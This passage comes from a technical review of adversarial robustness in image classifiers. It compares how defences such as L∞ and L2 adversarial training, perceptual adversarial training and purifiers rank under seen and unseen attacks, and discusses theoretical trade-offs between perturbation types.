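| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 |

The ranking reverses on both datasets. The L∞-trained network leads the L2-trained one by less than 10 points under the L∞ attack but trails it by 29 and 37 points under the L2 attack. The L2-trained network would rank first on either dataset by the average of the two scores or by the lower one. The size of the gap depends on the attack budgets, though, and a smaller L2 budget would probably narrow it.

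L2 training has a less consistent advantage under non-Lp attacks. In ImageNet-UA, the L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 4.8 points below the L∞-trained one on L∞ attacks and 3.9 points above it on UA2, but that whole lead comes from the JPEG attack. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline for unfamiliar attacks.

Their own CIFAR-10 results suggest that the recommendation has limits. On their version of the benchmark for that dataset, an L2-trained network scored 45.8 and an L∞-trained one 41.5. When they trained with half the perturbation budgets on a much larger set of generated images, the scores were 51.2 for L2 and 51.5 for L∞. L2 training no longer had an advantage, but the extra images may not be the only reason, since the budgets also changed.

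### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a defense that would resist many attacks without training on each of them. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), keeps the usual adversarial training procedure but limits the attacker by LPIPS distance instead of an Lp norm. If φ(x) is the list of a neural network's internal responses to image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, the LPIPS distance is

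d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

During training, the attacker may use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried measuring the distance with the network being trained and with a separate one, an older image classifier called AlexNet. A simplified version of LPA searches for the worst image at each training step.

They also checked whether LPIPS matches human judgement. Participants saw an original and an altered image one after the other and said whether the two were the same. The correlation between how often participants noticed an attack and the attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, was 0.94.

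For CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues report the share of images that survive every one of four attacks: L∞, L2, StAdv (warping) and ReColor. Of the 12 models they tested, these eight had the highest L∞ scores:

| Training | L∞ | Rank | All four attacks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES on L∞ | 52.5 | 1 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Standard L∞ | 49.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| All four attacks, average loss | 39.9 | 3 | 14.7 | 5 |
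| L2 | 39.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Manifold regularization | 36.8 | 5 | 21.2 | 4 |
| PAT, own distance | 30.2 | 6 | 21.9 | 2 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 28.7 | 7 | 27.8 | 1 |
| All four attacks, maximum loss | 25.7 | 8 | 21.4 | 3 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. Manifold regularization trains the network to respond similarly to an image and to randomly altered copies of it, without using adversarial examples.

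The two scores rank the models in the table in nearly opposite order (rho = −0.81). Including the four models left out of the table, which do badly on both scores, raises rho to 0.46 by widening the range of models.

PAT rises because its accuracy doesn't fall very low under any of the four attacks. The AlexNet version does worst against L∞, where it still gets 28.7% right, and it classifies nearly all of those images correctly under the other three attacks too. Standard L∞ training scores 20 points higher on L∞ but gets only 4.8% right under warping, so it can't score above 4.8% on the combined test.

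PAT also leads on a plain average over the four attacks, with 48.5% for the AlexNet version against 36.4% for TRADES, but the entire lead comes from warping. PAT scores 64.5% under warping, higher than the 53.9% of a network trained on that attack.

PAT did not train on these attacks, but calling them unseen slightly overstates how new they are to it. LPA succeeds on nearly all of the images that L2 or warping attacks can break, so training on perceptual attacks addresses much of the same vulnerability. The AlexNet version of PAT is also less accurate on unmodified images, at 71.6% compared with 86.8% for standard L∞ training. It remains vulnerable within its own threat model, where the full LPA attack reduces its accuracy to 9.8%.

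PAT keeps its lead over L∞ training on attacks that its designers didn't choose, but its lead over L2 training nearly disappears. On ImageNet-100, the version of PAT that uses its own distance averages 46.4% over Laidlaw and colleagues' five attacks (the same four plus a JPEG attack), compared with 39.5% for the L2-trained network. On Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks, also on ImageNet-100, PAT scored 26.2, an L2-trained network 25.0 and an L∞-trained network 17.5. The two studies used different L2-trained networks, so the smaller gap may come from a stronger baseline as well as from the new attacks.

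Adding variation regularization raised PAT's score to 29.5. This technique penalizes the network for responding differently to two altered versions of the same image.

### Average and worst-case leaders in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* compares 16 CIFAR-10 defenses on nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types are L1, L2, L∞, two warping attacks (StAdv and elastic), ReColor, two JPEG attacks, and an attack limited by LPIPS distance. Some strengths far exceed the customary ones, with L∞ budgets reaching about three times 8/255.

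A plain average over such a mixture would treat 20% against a nearly unbeatable attack as worse than 60% against a feeble one. MultiRobustBench corrects for difficulty with a competitiveness ratio. For a defense h and an attack P at one strength,

CR(h, P) = 100 × accuracy of h under P / best achievable accuracy under P

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so the benchmark uses the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on P itself, averaged over three training runs, as a reference. A defense with 30% accuracy has a ratio of 60 if the reference accuracy is 50%. A larger network can beat the reference and score above 100.

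One leaderboard ranks defenses by their average ratio over the 180 attacks and ordinary images, and the other by their lowest ratio. The top threes have no defense in common:

| Rank | Average leaderboard | Score | Worst-case leaderboard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta noise generation, extra data | 67.76 | PAT with variation regularization | 3.30 |
| 2 | L2 training with synthetic images | 65.44 | PAT | 3.04 |
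| 3 | Meta noise generation | 63.54 | Manifold regularization | 2.47 |

Meta noise generation trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, choosing one at random for each image, and adds noise that a second network learns to produce. The top three defenses on the worst-case leaderboard rank fourth to sixth on the average leaderboard, so none moves very far. Of the 16 defenses, these three also have the lowest accuracy on ordinary images, about 72%.

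The worst-case scores are so low that their order matters little. A score of 3.30 means some attack leaves the best defense with about a thirtieth of the reference accuracy. If the reference gets 50% under that attack, the defense gets less than 2%.

MultiRobustBench also tried dividing each defense's lowest accuracy by the reference's lowest accuracy, even if the two come from different attacks. The same three defenses stayed on top, but their order reversed. A similar change to the average score left that score's top three unchanged.

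Training on more of the test attacks doesn't guarantee a higher average rank. PAT ranks sixth, even though its training covers ordinary images and all 20 strengths of the LPIPS attack, which together make up 11.6% of the tests. The second-place network trained on L2 changes only up to 0.5, and its training covers 2.8% of the tests.

Differences in training data may be part of the reason. The second-place network was trained on an extra million synthetic images. MultiRobustBench trained a ResNet-18 with PAT and a million synthetic images, and its average score was 69.14, above the current leader's. That experiment used weaker Lp attacks, however, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

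Rebuffi and colleagues built two of the networks on the leaderboard with the same method and architecture, but trained one on L2 and the other on L∞. The L2 version ranks second overall and the L∞ version ranks seventh. Neither trained on warping, but the L∞ version has the best score of all 16 defenses against elastic warping, 38.48. PAT has the best score on StAdv, 50.35, which fits its strong results under warping in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

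Meta noise generation also did well on an independent set of attacks. It scored 51.1 on Kaufmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 39.8 for an L∞-trained network. Single-norm training can also reach this level, since the L∞-trained network that used the much larger generated dataset scored 51.5.

### A purifier that leads on seen and unseen attacks

Some defenses appear to avoid the trade-off between attacks. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that cleans up an image before classifying it. It adds random noise to the image and hides random patches. A generative network, called the purifier, then reconstructs the picture, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

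Earlier purifiers mostly used a generative network without fine-tuning it. Lin and colleagues fine-tune theirs on attacked images so that a fixed classifier labels its reconstructions correctly. The fine-tuning improves accuracy on known attacks, while randomly damaging the image before reconstruction should break up perturbations of any type.

They compared AToP with other defenses on CIFAR-10, using the same L∞, L2 and warping budgets as Laidlaw and colleagues:

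| Defense | L∞ | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| AToP | 71.2 | 73.4 | 56.4 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| PAT, own distance | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| Standard L∞ training | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |

AToP ranks first under all three attacks, and DiffPure, an earlier purifier based on a diffusion model, ranks second. Both score about 15 points lower under warping than under L∞. Further down, PAT and standard L∞ training swap places as before.

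The order of the two purifiers, AToP and DiffPure, is uncertain. Lin and colleagues tested robustness on 512 randomly chosen images, so each purifier's score has a standard error of about two points, and AToP's leads over DiffPure range from 1.2 to 2.5 points.

The purifiers' lead over the other defenses is much too large to be sampling error, but part of it may arise because the attacks work poorly on purifiers. Both purifiers behave randomly, so RobustBench would exclude them from its ranking. Lin and colleagues averaged over the randomness when they ran AutoAttack, which makes an inflated score less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the attacks do work poorly on purifiers in general, they could inflate the purifiers' scores in all three columns and make their lead look more consistent than it is.

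## Does training harder against one attack cost a defense places on others?

The defenses on a leaderboard differ in architecture, training data and training method, so a fall in rank under new attacks doesn't show which difference caused it. In the largest experiment that changed one setting at a time, raising the L∞ training budget improved scores on unseen attacks at first and then lowered them, while the L∞ score kept rising. Raising the L2 budget caused almost no such decline.

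### How the earlier ImageNet-UA scores a model

That experiment comes from the 2019 benchmark ImageNet-UA, whose name Kaufmann and colleagues later reused. It used 48 ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet-100, one for each combination of eight attacks and six training budgets. The attacks were L∞, L2, L1, JPEG, Elastic (a warp), Fog, Snow and Gabor (patterned noise).

The training procedure drew each batch's budget at random between zero and the nominal ε, so a network with a nominal L∞ budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale) trained with an average budget of 4. The attacks were also targeted, meaning each one tried to produce a particular wrong label. That is harder than causing any mistake at all, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be under untargeted attacks with the same budget.

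Like the competitiveness ratio in *MultiRobustBench*, the benchmark's score divides a network's accuracy by the accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack can reach. For a network M and an attack A at six test budgets, the score, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, is

UAR(A, M) = 100 × (sum of M's accuracies under A) / (sum of the reference accuracies for A)

The six reference accuracies for L∞ are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which add up to 362.8. A UAR of 89.1 then means that a network's own six accuracies add up to about 323, or 54% on average. The three smallest budgets supply two-thirds of the denominator, so mild attacks count for more than severe ones. (The competitiveness ratio avoids this by dividing at each strength separately.)

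The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the UARs for the L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks. It leaves out L∞ and L2, so a network trained against either is scored only on attacks it wasn't trained on. An undefended ResNet-50 has an mUAR of about 14.

### Raising the L∞ budget

The six L∞-trained networks differ only in their training budget:

| Training ε | UAR(L∞) | Rank | mUAR | Rank |
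|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 6 | 30.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 5 | 36.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 4 | 42.3 | 1 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 3 | 42.2 | 2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 1 | 37.5 | 3 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 2 | 31.8 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 24, so rho is 1 − 144/210, or about 0.31. Six of the 15 pairs are reversals, which makes tau 0.20.

These figures combine two parts of the table that differ sharply. From ε = 1 to ε = 4, both scores rise and the two rankings agree perfectly. Among the four networks from ε = 4 upwards, rho is −0.8 and five of the six pairs are reversed. One of those reversals, between ε = 4 and ε = 8, depends on a difference of only 0.1 points and should be disregarded. mUAR falls much further between ε = 8 and ε = 32, by 10.4 points, while the L∞ score rises by 5.5. The designers repeated some of the training runs with other random seeds and found only minor deviations.

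Even the network trained with the largest budget has more than twice the mUAR of an undefended one. L∞ training at these budgets still helps against unseen attacks, but less than milder L∞ training does.

The decline also begins at budgets somewhat above the usual ones. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, and mUAR is highest for networks trained with a maximum budget of 4 or 8. Training at the usual budget therefore puts a network near the peak, but continuing to raise ε to improve its L∞ score moves it past that peak.

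### Comparing L2 training

The same experiment with L2 training gives a different result. The table shows the strongest networks of each kind, along with their accuracy on ordinary images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | UAR(L∞) | UAR(L2) | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
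| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The L2 budgets look huge because they measure the length of a list of about 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 255.

The four L2-trained networks rank in the same order on L2 attacks and on mUAR. Among all seven networks, the two trained with the largest L∞ budgets are the top two on L∞ attacks but the bottom two on mUAR. The rank correlation (rho) between those two rankings is −0.5, though it would be higher if the weakly trained networks were included.

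Raising the L∞ training budget from ε = 8 to ε = 32 lowers the L2 score by 30 points, a larger drop than in mUAR. But networks trained harder on L2 also do better on L∞.

The choice of attacks may favour L2 training somewhat. mUAR counts both L1 and JPEG attacks. L1 is another Lp attack, and a JPEG attack accounted for L2 training's whole lead over L∞ training in the later ImageNet-UA. But the designers report that L2 training also improves scores substantially on Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which have little in common with an L2 change, though not on Fog.

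An earlier experiment by the same group supports the same conclusion. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared L2 training at budgets from 300 to 4800 with L∞ training at budgets from 1 to 16. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under L1, L2, JPEG and Elastic attacks. This held at every L∞ budget where training helped, so the result doesn't depend on how L2 budgets are matched to L∞ budgets.

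### Does lower accuracy on ordinary images explain the decline?

In the L∞ experiment, accuracy on unattacked images falls from 86.2% at ε = 1 to 70.8% at ε = 32. This drop alone could lower the network's scores on every attack, because a network that misclassifies an image before an attack will rarely classify it correctly afterwards. UAR is sensitive to the drop because it weights mild attacks so heavily.

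Within a single norm, lower ordinary accuracy probably does explain most of the cost. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at five L∞ budgets and tested each one at all five. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD:

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
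| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

The four adversarially trained networks rank in exactly opposite orders at test budgets of 1/255 and 8/255. The same reversal occurs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a larger network, the reversal is exact only on CIFAR-10, because on the other two datasets training at 2/255 slightly beats training at 1/255 even at a test budget of 1/255.

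Under a 1/255 attack, the network trained at 8/255 scores 6.5 points lower than the one trained at 1/255. It ranks lower only because it is 9 points less accurate on ordinary images. It resists the attack slightly better, keeping 95% of its ordinary accuracy compared with 93% for the other network.

The decline in mUAR doesn't follow this pattern. If mUAR had shrunk in proportion to ordinary accuracy, it would have fallen from 42.2 at ε = 8 to about 37.4 at ε = 32, but it fell to 31.8. By this estimate, lower ordinary accuracy accounts for just under half of the decline.

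The L2-trained networks suggest that lost accuracy on ordinary images may not explain why mUAR falls at large L∞ budgets. Raising the L2 budget from 2400 to 4800 lowers that accuracy by 8.5 points, almost as much as raising the L∞ budget from 8 to 32 does (9.0 points). But mUAR falls by only 0.2 points with the larger L2 budget, compared with 10.4 with the larger L∞ budget. The L2 network at ε = 4800 is also less accurate on ordinary images than the L∞ network at ε = 32, yet its mUAR is nearly 19 points higher. Something else about L∞ training at large budgets must therefore lower mUAR.

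Training harder against attacks other than L∞ can also lower a defense's scores on the rest. The earlier ImageNet-UA includes networks trained only on Elastic. As their training budget rises from 2 to 4 to 8, their UAR rises from 68 to 81 to 91 on Elastic but falls from 37 to 36 to 31 on L∞. Kang and colleagues also found that training against warps of at least four pixels generally raised accuracy under warps of that size and lowered it under every other attack they tried. They point out that testing each attack at a single budget could not have revealed this.

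Hou and Liu's own method shows that a network can gain accuracy at one budget without losing it at another. They trained one network at all five L∞ budgets, with the budget as an extra input that rescales the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this network beat the best specialised one at every budget except zero. It did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where the larger version scored 21.82% at 8/255, against 39.61% for the network trained at that budget. The method also needs an estimate of the attack's budget, which a real attacker won't supply.

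### Training on two attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to train on more than one attack. In experiments for the earlier ImageNet-UA, each image was attacked in two ways, and the model trained on whichever version gave the higher loss. This takes about twice as much computation as training on one attack.

Adding L∞ to L2 training made almost no difference, raising the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. At the two largest pairs of budgets, the L∞ score was 0.4 and 1.1 points higher than with L2 training alone. With an L∞ budget of 16 and an L2 budget of 4800, the L∞ score was 81.5, well below the 89.1 of the network trained on L∞ alone at ε = 16. The L2 version of an image probably had the higher loss most of the time, so the network would rarely have trained on the L∞ version.

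Adding L2 to the training of the L∞ network at ε = 16 raises its mUAR from 37.5 to 50.9. The network would lose its first place on L∞ attacks but rank above every single-norm network in the last table on mUAR.

Other combinations did worse. Training on L∞ and L1 together gave lower scores on both attacks than training on L1 alone, at every L1 budget. At the largest L1 budget, L1 training scored 59 on L∞ and 87 on L1, while joint training scored 44 and 62. The lower L∞ score is odd because joint training included L∞ attacks, and the training process may have failed. The L∞ and Elastic combination was also erratic, with L∞ scores of 68, 35 and 69 at three successive pairs of budgets.

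Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, likewise found that networks trained on several attacks are less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that ordinary classifiers handle easily, joint training on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks gave only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute part of that shortfall to gradient masking.

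A second attack can also lower a defense's score on a third. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares L2 training with joint training on L2 and StAdv, a warping attack. The joint version in this table averages the losses from the two attacks:

| Training | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 83.95 | 10.65 | 7.67 | 49.22 | 37.87 |
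| L2 and StAdv | 77.68 | 74.32 | 7.57 | 31.33 | 47.73 |
| L2 with regularization | 84.41 | 28.23 | 25.22 | 54.70 | 48.14 |

Compared with L2 training, joint training raises accuracy by 64 points under warping but lowers it by 18 under ReColor, an attack neither network trained on. Two other ways of combining the attacks in training lower accuracy under ReColor by 20 and 22 points. Joint training would rank above L2 training by average accuracy over the four attacks, but below it by accuracy under ReColor alone.

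The model in the last row trains only on L2 attacks but adds a regularization term to the training objective. It improves on plain L2 training under all four attacks and has the highest average of the three. The share of images still classified correctly under every attack rises from 3.16% to 18.01%, compared with 7.44% for joint training. Ordinary accuracy falls by half a point. Changing how a network learns from one attack can therefore improve its robustness to unseen attacks more than adding another attack to training.

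### Larger networks

*MultiRobustBench* held the training attack fixed and varied network size, training length and the amount of data. The size experiment used four networks, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, on CIFAR-10. Each was trained on LPIPS, L∞ or L2 attacks, or on a mixture of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, with three runs per setting.

The two smaller networks generally had better average competitiveness ratios than the two larger ones, whichever attack they were trained on. *MultiRobustBench* concludes that larger models are "more likely to overfit to seen attack types". If so, larger networks should do at least as well as smaller ones on the seen attack but worse on unseen ones.

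The scores for each attack type under LPIPS training don't fit that account. The larger networks did worse on LPIPS, the attack they trained on, as well as on the Lp, JPEG and Elastic attacks, and generally on ordinary images. They tended to do better only on StAdv and ReColor, both unseen in training. A simpler explanation is that the larger networks trained poorly, perhaps because every network had the same schedule of 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

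The L∞ results come closer to supporting the claim. ResNet-101 was much more accurate than the smaller networks on ordinary images but had a lower average ratio over the attacks. But that average includes L∞ attacks, so it can't show whether the larger network did better against those and worse against the others.

*MultiRobustBench* also cites its stability constant, which was higher for larger networks trained on L∞ or L2. For a seen attack P and any tested attack Q of similar difficulty, it is the largest value of

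|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| / |difficulty of P − difficulty of Q|

An attack's difficulty is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on it, and two attacks count as similar if their difficulties are within 3 points. A high constant means accuracy drops sharply between a seen attack and some attack of similar difficulty. But ordinary images count as a seen attack of zero strength, so better accuracy on them can raise the constant even if nothing else changes. A single pair of attacks with nearly equal difficulty can also determine the constant. It is therefore weak support for the claim about overfitting.

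Size looks more helpful outside adversarial training. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on six kinds of altered images, including random noise, geometric masks and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an average reduction of 13.4% in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in data with 3.2%. These models differ in many ways besides size, and the alterations weren't tuned to each model, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment with ResNets. Zimmerli also found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50 models helped with structural changes but not colour changes.

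### Longer training and more data

Longer training tends to raise a defense's average score and lower its worst one. *MultiRobustBench* trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and tested them every five. The average competitiveness ratio generally rose throughout, but for L∞ and L2 training, the worst-case ratio dropped within the first 50 epochs and then stayed about level. Part of that early drop occurs because an untrained network classifying images into ten classes is right about 10% of the time under any attack, while a trained one can be wrong nearly every time.

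When the network was trained against LPIPS attacks, its score on those attacks began to fall after about 100 epochs, while its scores on most unseen attacks were highest at the end of training. The exception was Elastic, whose score fell during training. Adding Elastic attacks to the training barely changed the score curves. The drop on LPIPS attacks apparently came from overfitting the training images rather than the type of attack.

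Adding a million synthetic images to the training data produced the clearest case of a defense improving against the attack it trained on while getting worse against others. The extra images improved the average ratio for every training attack. The worst-case ratio stayed about the same for LPIPS and L∞ training, fell for L2 training and rose for the mixture of three norms. With the extra images, the LPIPS-trained network scored higher on LPIPS, all three Lp norms and both JPEG attacks, but no better on Elastic and significantly lower on StAdv and ReColor.

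StAdv and ReColor were also the two attacks on which larger LPIPS-trained networks did better, while they did worse on the rest. In both experiments, scores on these two attacks moved in the opposite direction from scores on LPIPS and Lp attacks. An evaluation made up mostly of Lp and JPEG attacks would therefore favour the smaller network and the extra data, while one made up of StAdv and ReColor would favour the larger network and the original data.

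## Why can robustness to one kind of distortion fail to carry over to another?

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes in the set Δ used during training. Whether it also protects against other changes depends on how much they overlap with Δ and on which image features the network learns to use.

### How the L∞ and L2 sets differ

An L∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, well beyond the L2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker instead picks each change uniformly at random within the L∞ budget, the L2 length is almost always very close to 1.0, so nearly all of the L∞ set, by volume, lies outside the L2 set.

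An L2 attack can exceed the L∞ limit of 8/255 by concentrating its change on a small part of the image. A change of L2 length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values moves each one by only 2.3/255, well within the limit. Spread evenly over 254 values, about 8% of the image, it moves each by 8/255. With fewer values it exceeds the limit, and with a single value it moves that value by 0.5.

A defender could enlarge one set until it contains the other, but this would take a very large budget. The L2 budget would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.74 for its set to contain the L∞ set. Enlarging the L∞ set instead would require a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

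The two attacks also threaten different features. Suppose a classifier's decision rests on a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w. An L∞ attacker with budget ε can shift that sum by ε Σ|w|, and an L2 attacker can shift it by ε √(Σw²). Here are the largest shifts for two sums whose weights have the same L2 length of 1:

| What the sum uses | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
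| All 3,072 values equally | 1.74 | 0.50 |
| A single value | 0.03 | 0.50 |

L∞ training heavily penalizes a network for adding up weak evidence from the whole image but hardly penalizes it for relying on a few pixel values. L2 training penalizes both equally.

### Why a small warp is a large Lp change

If a 32 by 32 picture whose left half is black and right half is white is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person would barely notice. But one column of 32 pixels switches between black and white, and the three colour values in each pixel change by 1, so 96 values change in total. The change has an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and an L2 size of √96 ≈ 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget. Its L1 size is 96, about 12 times the budget that Tramèr and Boneh use for CIFAR-10. Even a shift of a tenth of a pixel, with the colours blended at the edge, is about three times the L∞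 budget.

The same shift can change many pixel values in a detailed picture and none in a plain grey one, so no fixed Lp budget corresponds to a given amount of warping. Muthukumar (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, describes it as widely recognized that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured both how noticeable distortions are to people and how large they are in Lp distance. Participants judged 17% of images warped at a medium budget to be different from the original, compared with 11% of images with L∞ changes of 4/255 and 4.1% of identical pairs. The attacks are roughly equally noticeable to people, but their Lp distances vary widely, so covering all of them with L∞ or L2 training would require a huge budget and produce a poor classifier. Their perceptual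 distance gives similar values for the different attacks, which they say is why perceptual adversarial training carries over better.

Training on warps doesn't protect against Lp attacks either. A CIFAR-10 network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on warping classified 53.9% of images correctly under warping, but only 0.1% under L∞ attacks and 0.2% under L2 attacks. Doubling the warping budget in training raised accuracy to 76.1% under warping, but only to 0.2% under L∞ and 0.5% under L2, so weak training doesn't explain why the protection failed to carry over.

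### When robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another

Different sets leave open whether a better network could resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for one simple kind of data, no classifier can. Each example in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
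- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

A weak feature says almost nothing alone, but the sum of all of them predicts the label well. With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.02. The theorem uses an L∞ budget of 2η, here 0.04, and an L1 budget of 2. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞, 0.04 | L1, 2 |
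|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

The L∞ attacker moves every weak feature by 0.04, which makes them all look as if they came from the other class. An L1 attacker would need a total change of 400 to do that, but needs only 2 to reverse the strong feature.

No way of combining the features can make a classifier robust to both attacks. After the L∞ attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature that still points to +1 and weak features that now point to −1. An example of class −1 shows the same pattern after an L1 attack reverses its strong feature. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

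Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case. Then

accuracy under L∞ = (1 + a − b)/2

accuracy under L1 = (1 + b − a)/2

These add up to 1 for every classifier. Both attacks are particular changes within the budgets, and a real attacker may find worse ones, so robust accuracy averaged over the two attacks can't exceed 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer also reaches 50%. More training data or a larger network wouldn't raise this limit.

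The L2 norm falls between the two. In the same example, reversing the weak features takes an L2 change of 4 and reversing the strong one takes 2, so neither kind of feature is much safer than the other. This fits the finding that L2 training tends to carry over to more attacks than L∞ training, though the model is too simple to explain it.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, add a little random noise to the strong feature, and let the spatial attacker move it to any of N positions. If a classifier ignores those positions and relies on the remaining weak features, the L∞ attack defeats it. If it uses the strong feature, the spatial attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction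 give N = 49, where 1/√N is still 0.14 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the general formula gives only a weak bound for realistic shifts.

### What the theorem leaves open about real images

The proof holds only when the budgets are large enough to reverse each kind of feature. For other budgets, Tramèr and Boneh show that a nonlinear classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks on the same data. They also say that their data are much simpler than real data, and that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial image statistics, which share some properties with the weak features.

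People can still recognize most pictures after either kind of attack, so natural images must contain information that survives both. The theorem therefore makes more sense as a description of what networks tend to use than as a limit on natural images. However, the attackers tuned their changes to fool networks, and might fool people more often if they could tune them for that.

Tramèr and Boneh found trade-offs on real images too, but milder ones on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the handwritten digits:

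| Dataset and training | Accuracy under L∞ | Accuracy under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 |
| MNIST, L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 |

The L∞ and L1 budgets were 0.3 and 10 for MNIST, and 4/255 and 2000/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST results roughly match the theorem, but the CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 keeps most of its robustness under L∞. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to almost 120%, which would be impossible in the simple model.

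On MNIST, the L∞-trained network learned first-layer filters that act as thresholds at pixel values of about 0.3 and 0.7. Nearly every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push one across a threshold. An L1 attacker can change a few pixels by much more, so the thresholds no longer help. Under L1 attacks, this network does no better than an undefended one, which scores 12.4%.

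### Bounding the extra loss on an unseen attack

Developers can't use theorems about special data to decide what to change in a real network. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) instead examines how far an attack can move a network's internal features. It calls the set of distortions seen in training S and assumes that the attacker at test time has a larger set T that contains S. For a network trained on L∞ changes, for example, T could contain both L∞ changes and warps.

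Write h(x) for the features that a network computes from image x. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered copies of the same image, averaged over images:

V(h, T) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Their bound is

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how much the final classifier can magnify a difference in features, and ρ limits how much the loss can magnify a difference in the classifier's outputs. Because T contains S, the most damaging copies of an image in S and in T both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than that image's share of the variation. Multiplying this share by σ and ρ gives a limit on the difference in loss for that image, and averaging over images gives the bound.

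The developer doesn't know T, so Dai and colleagues need a function that limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S, which the developer can measure. No such function exists in general if S contains only the unaltered image, because every network then has zero variation over S, however it behaves under attack.

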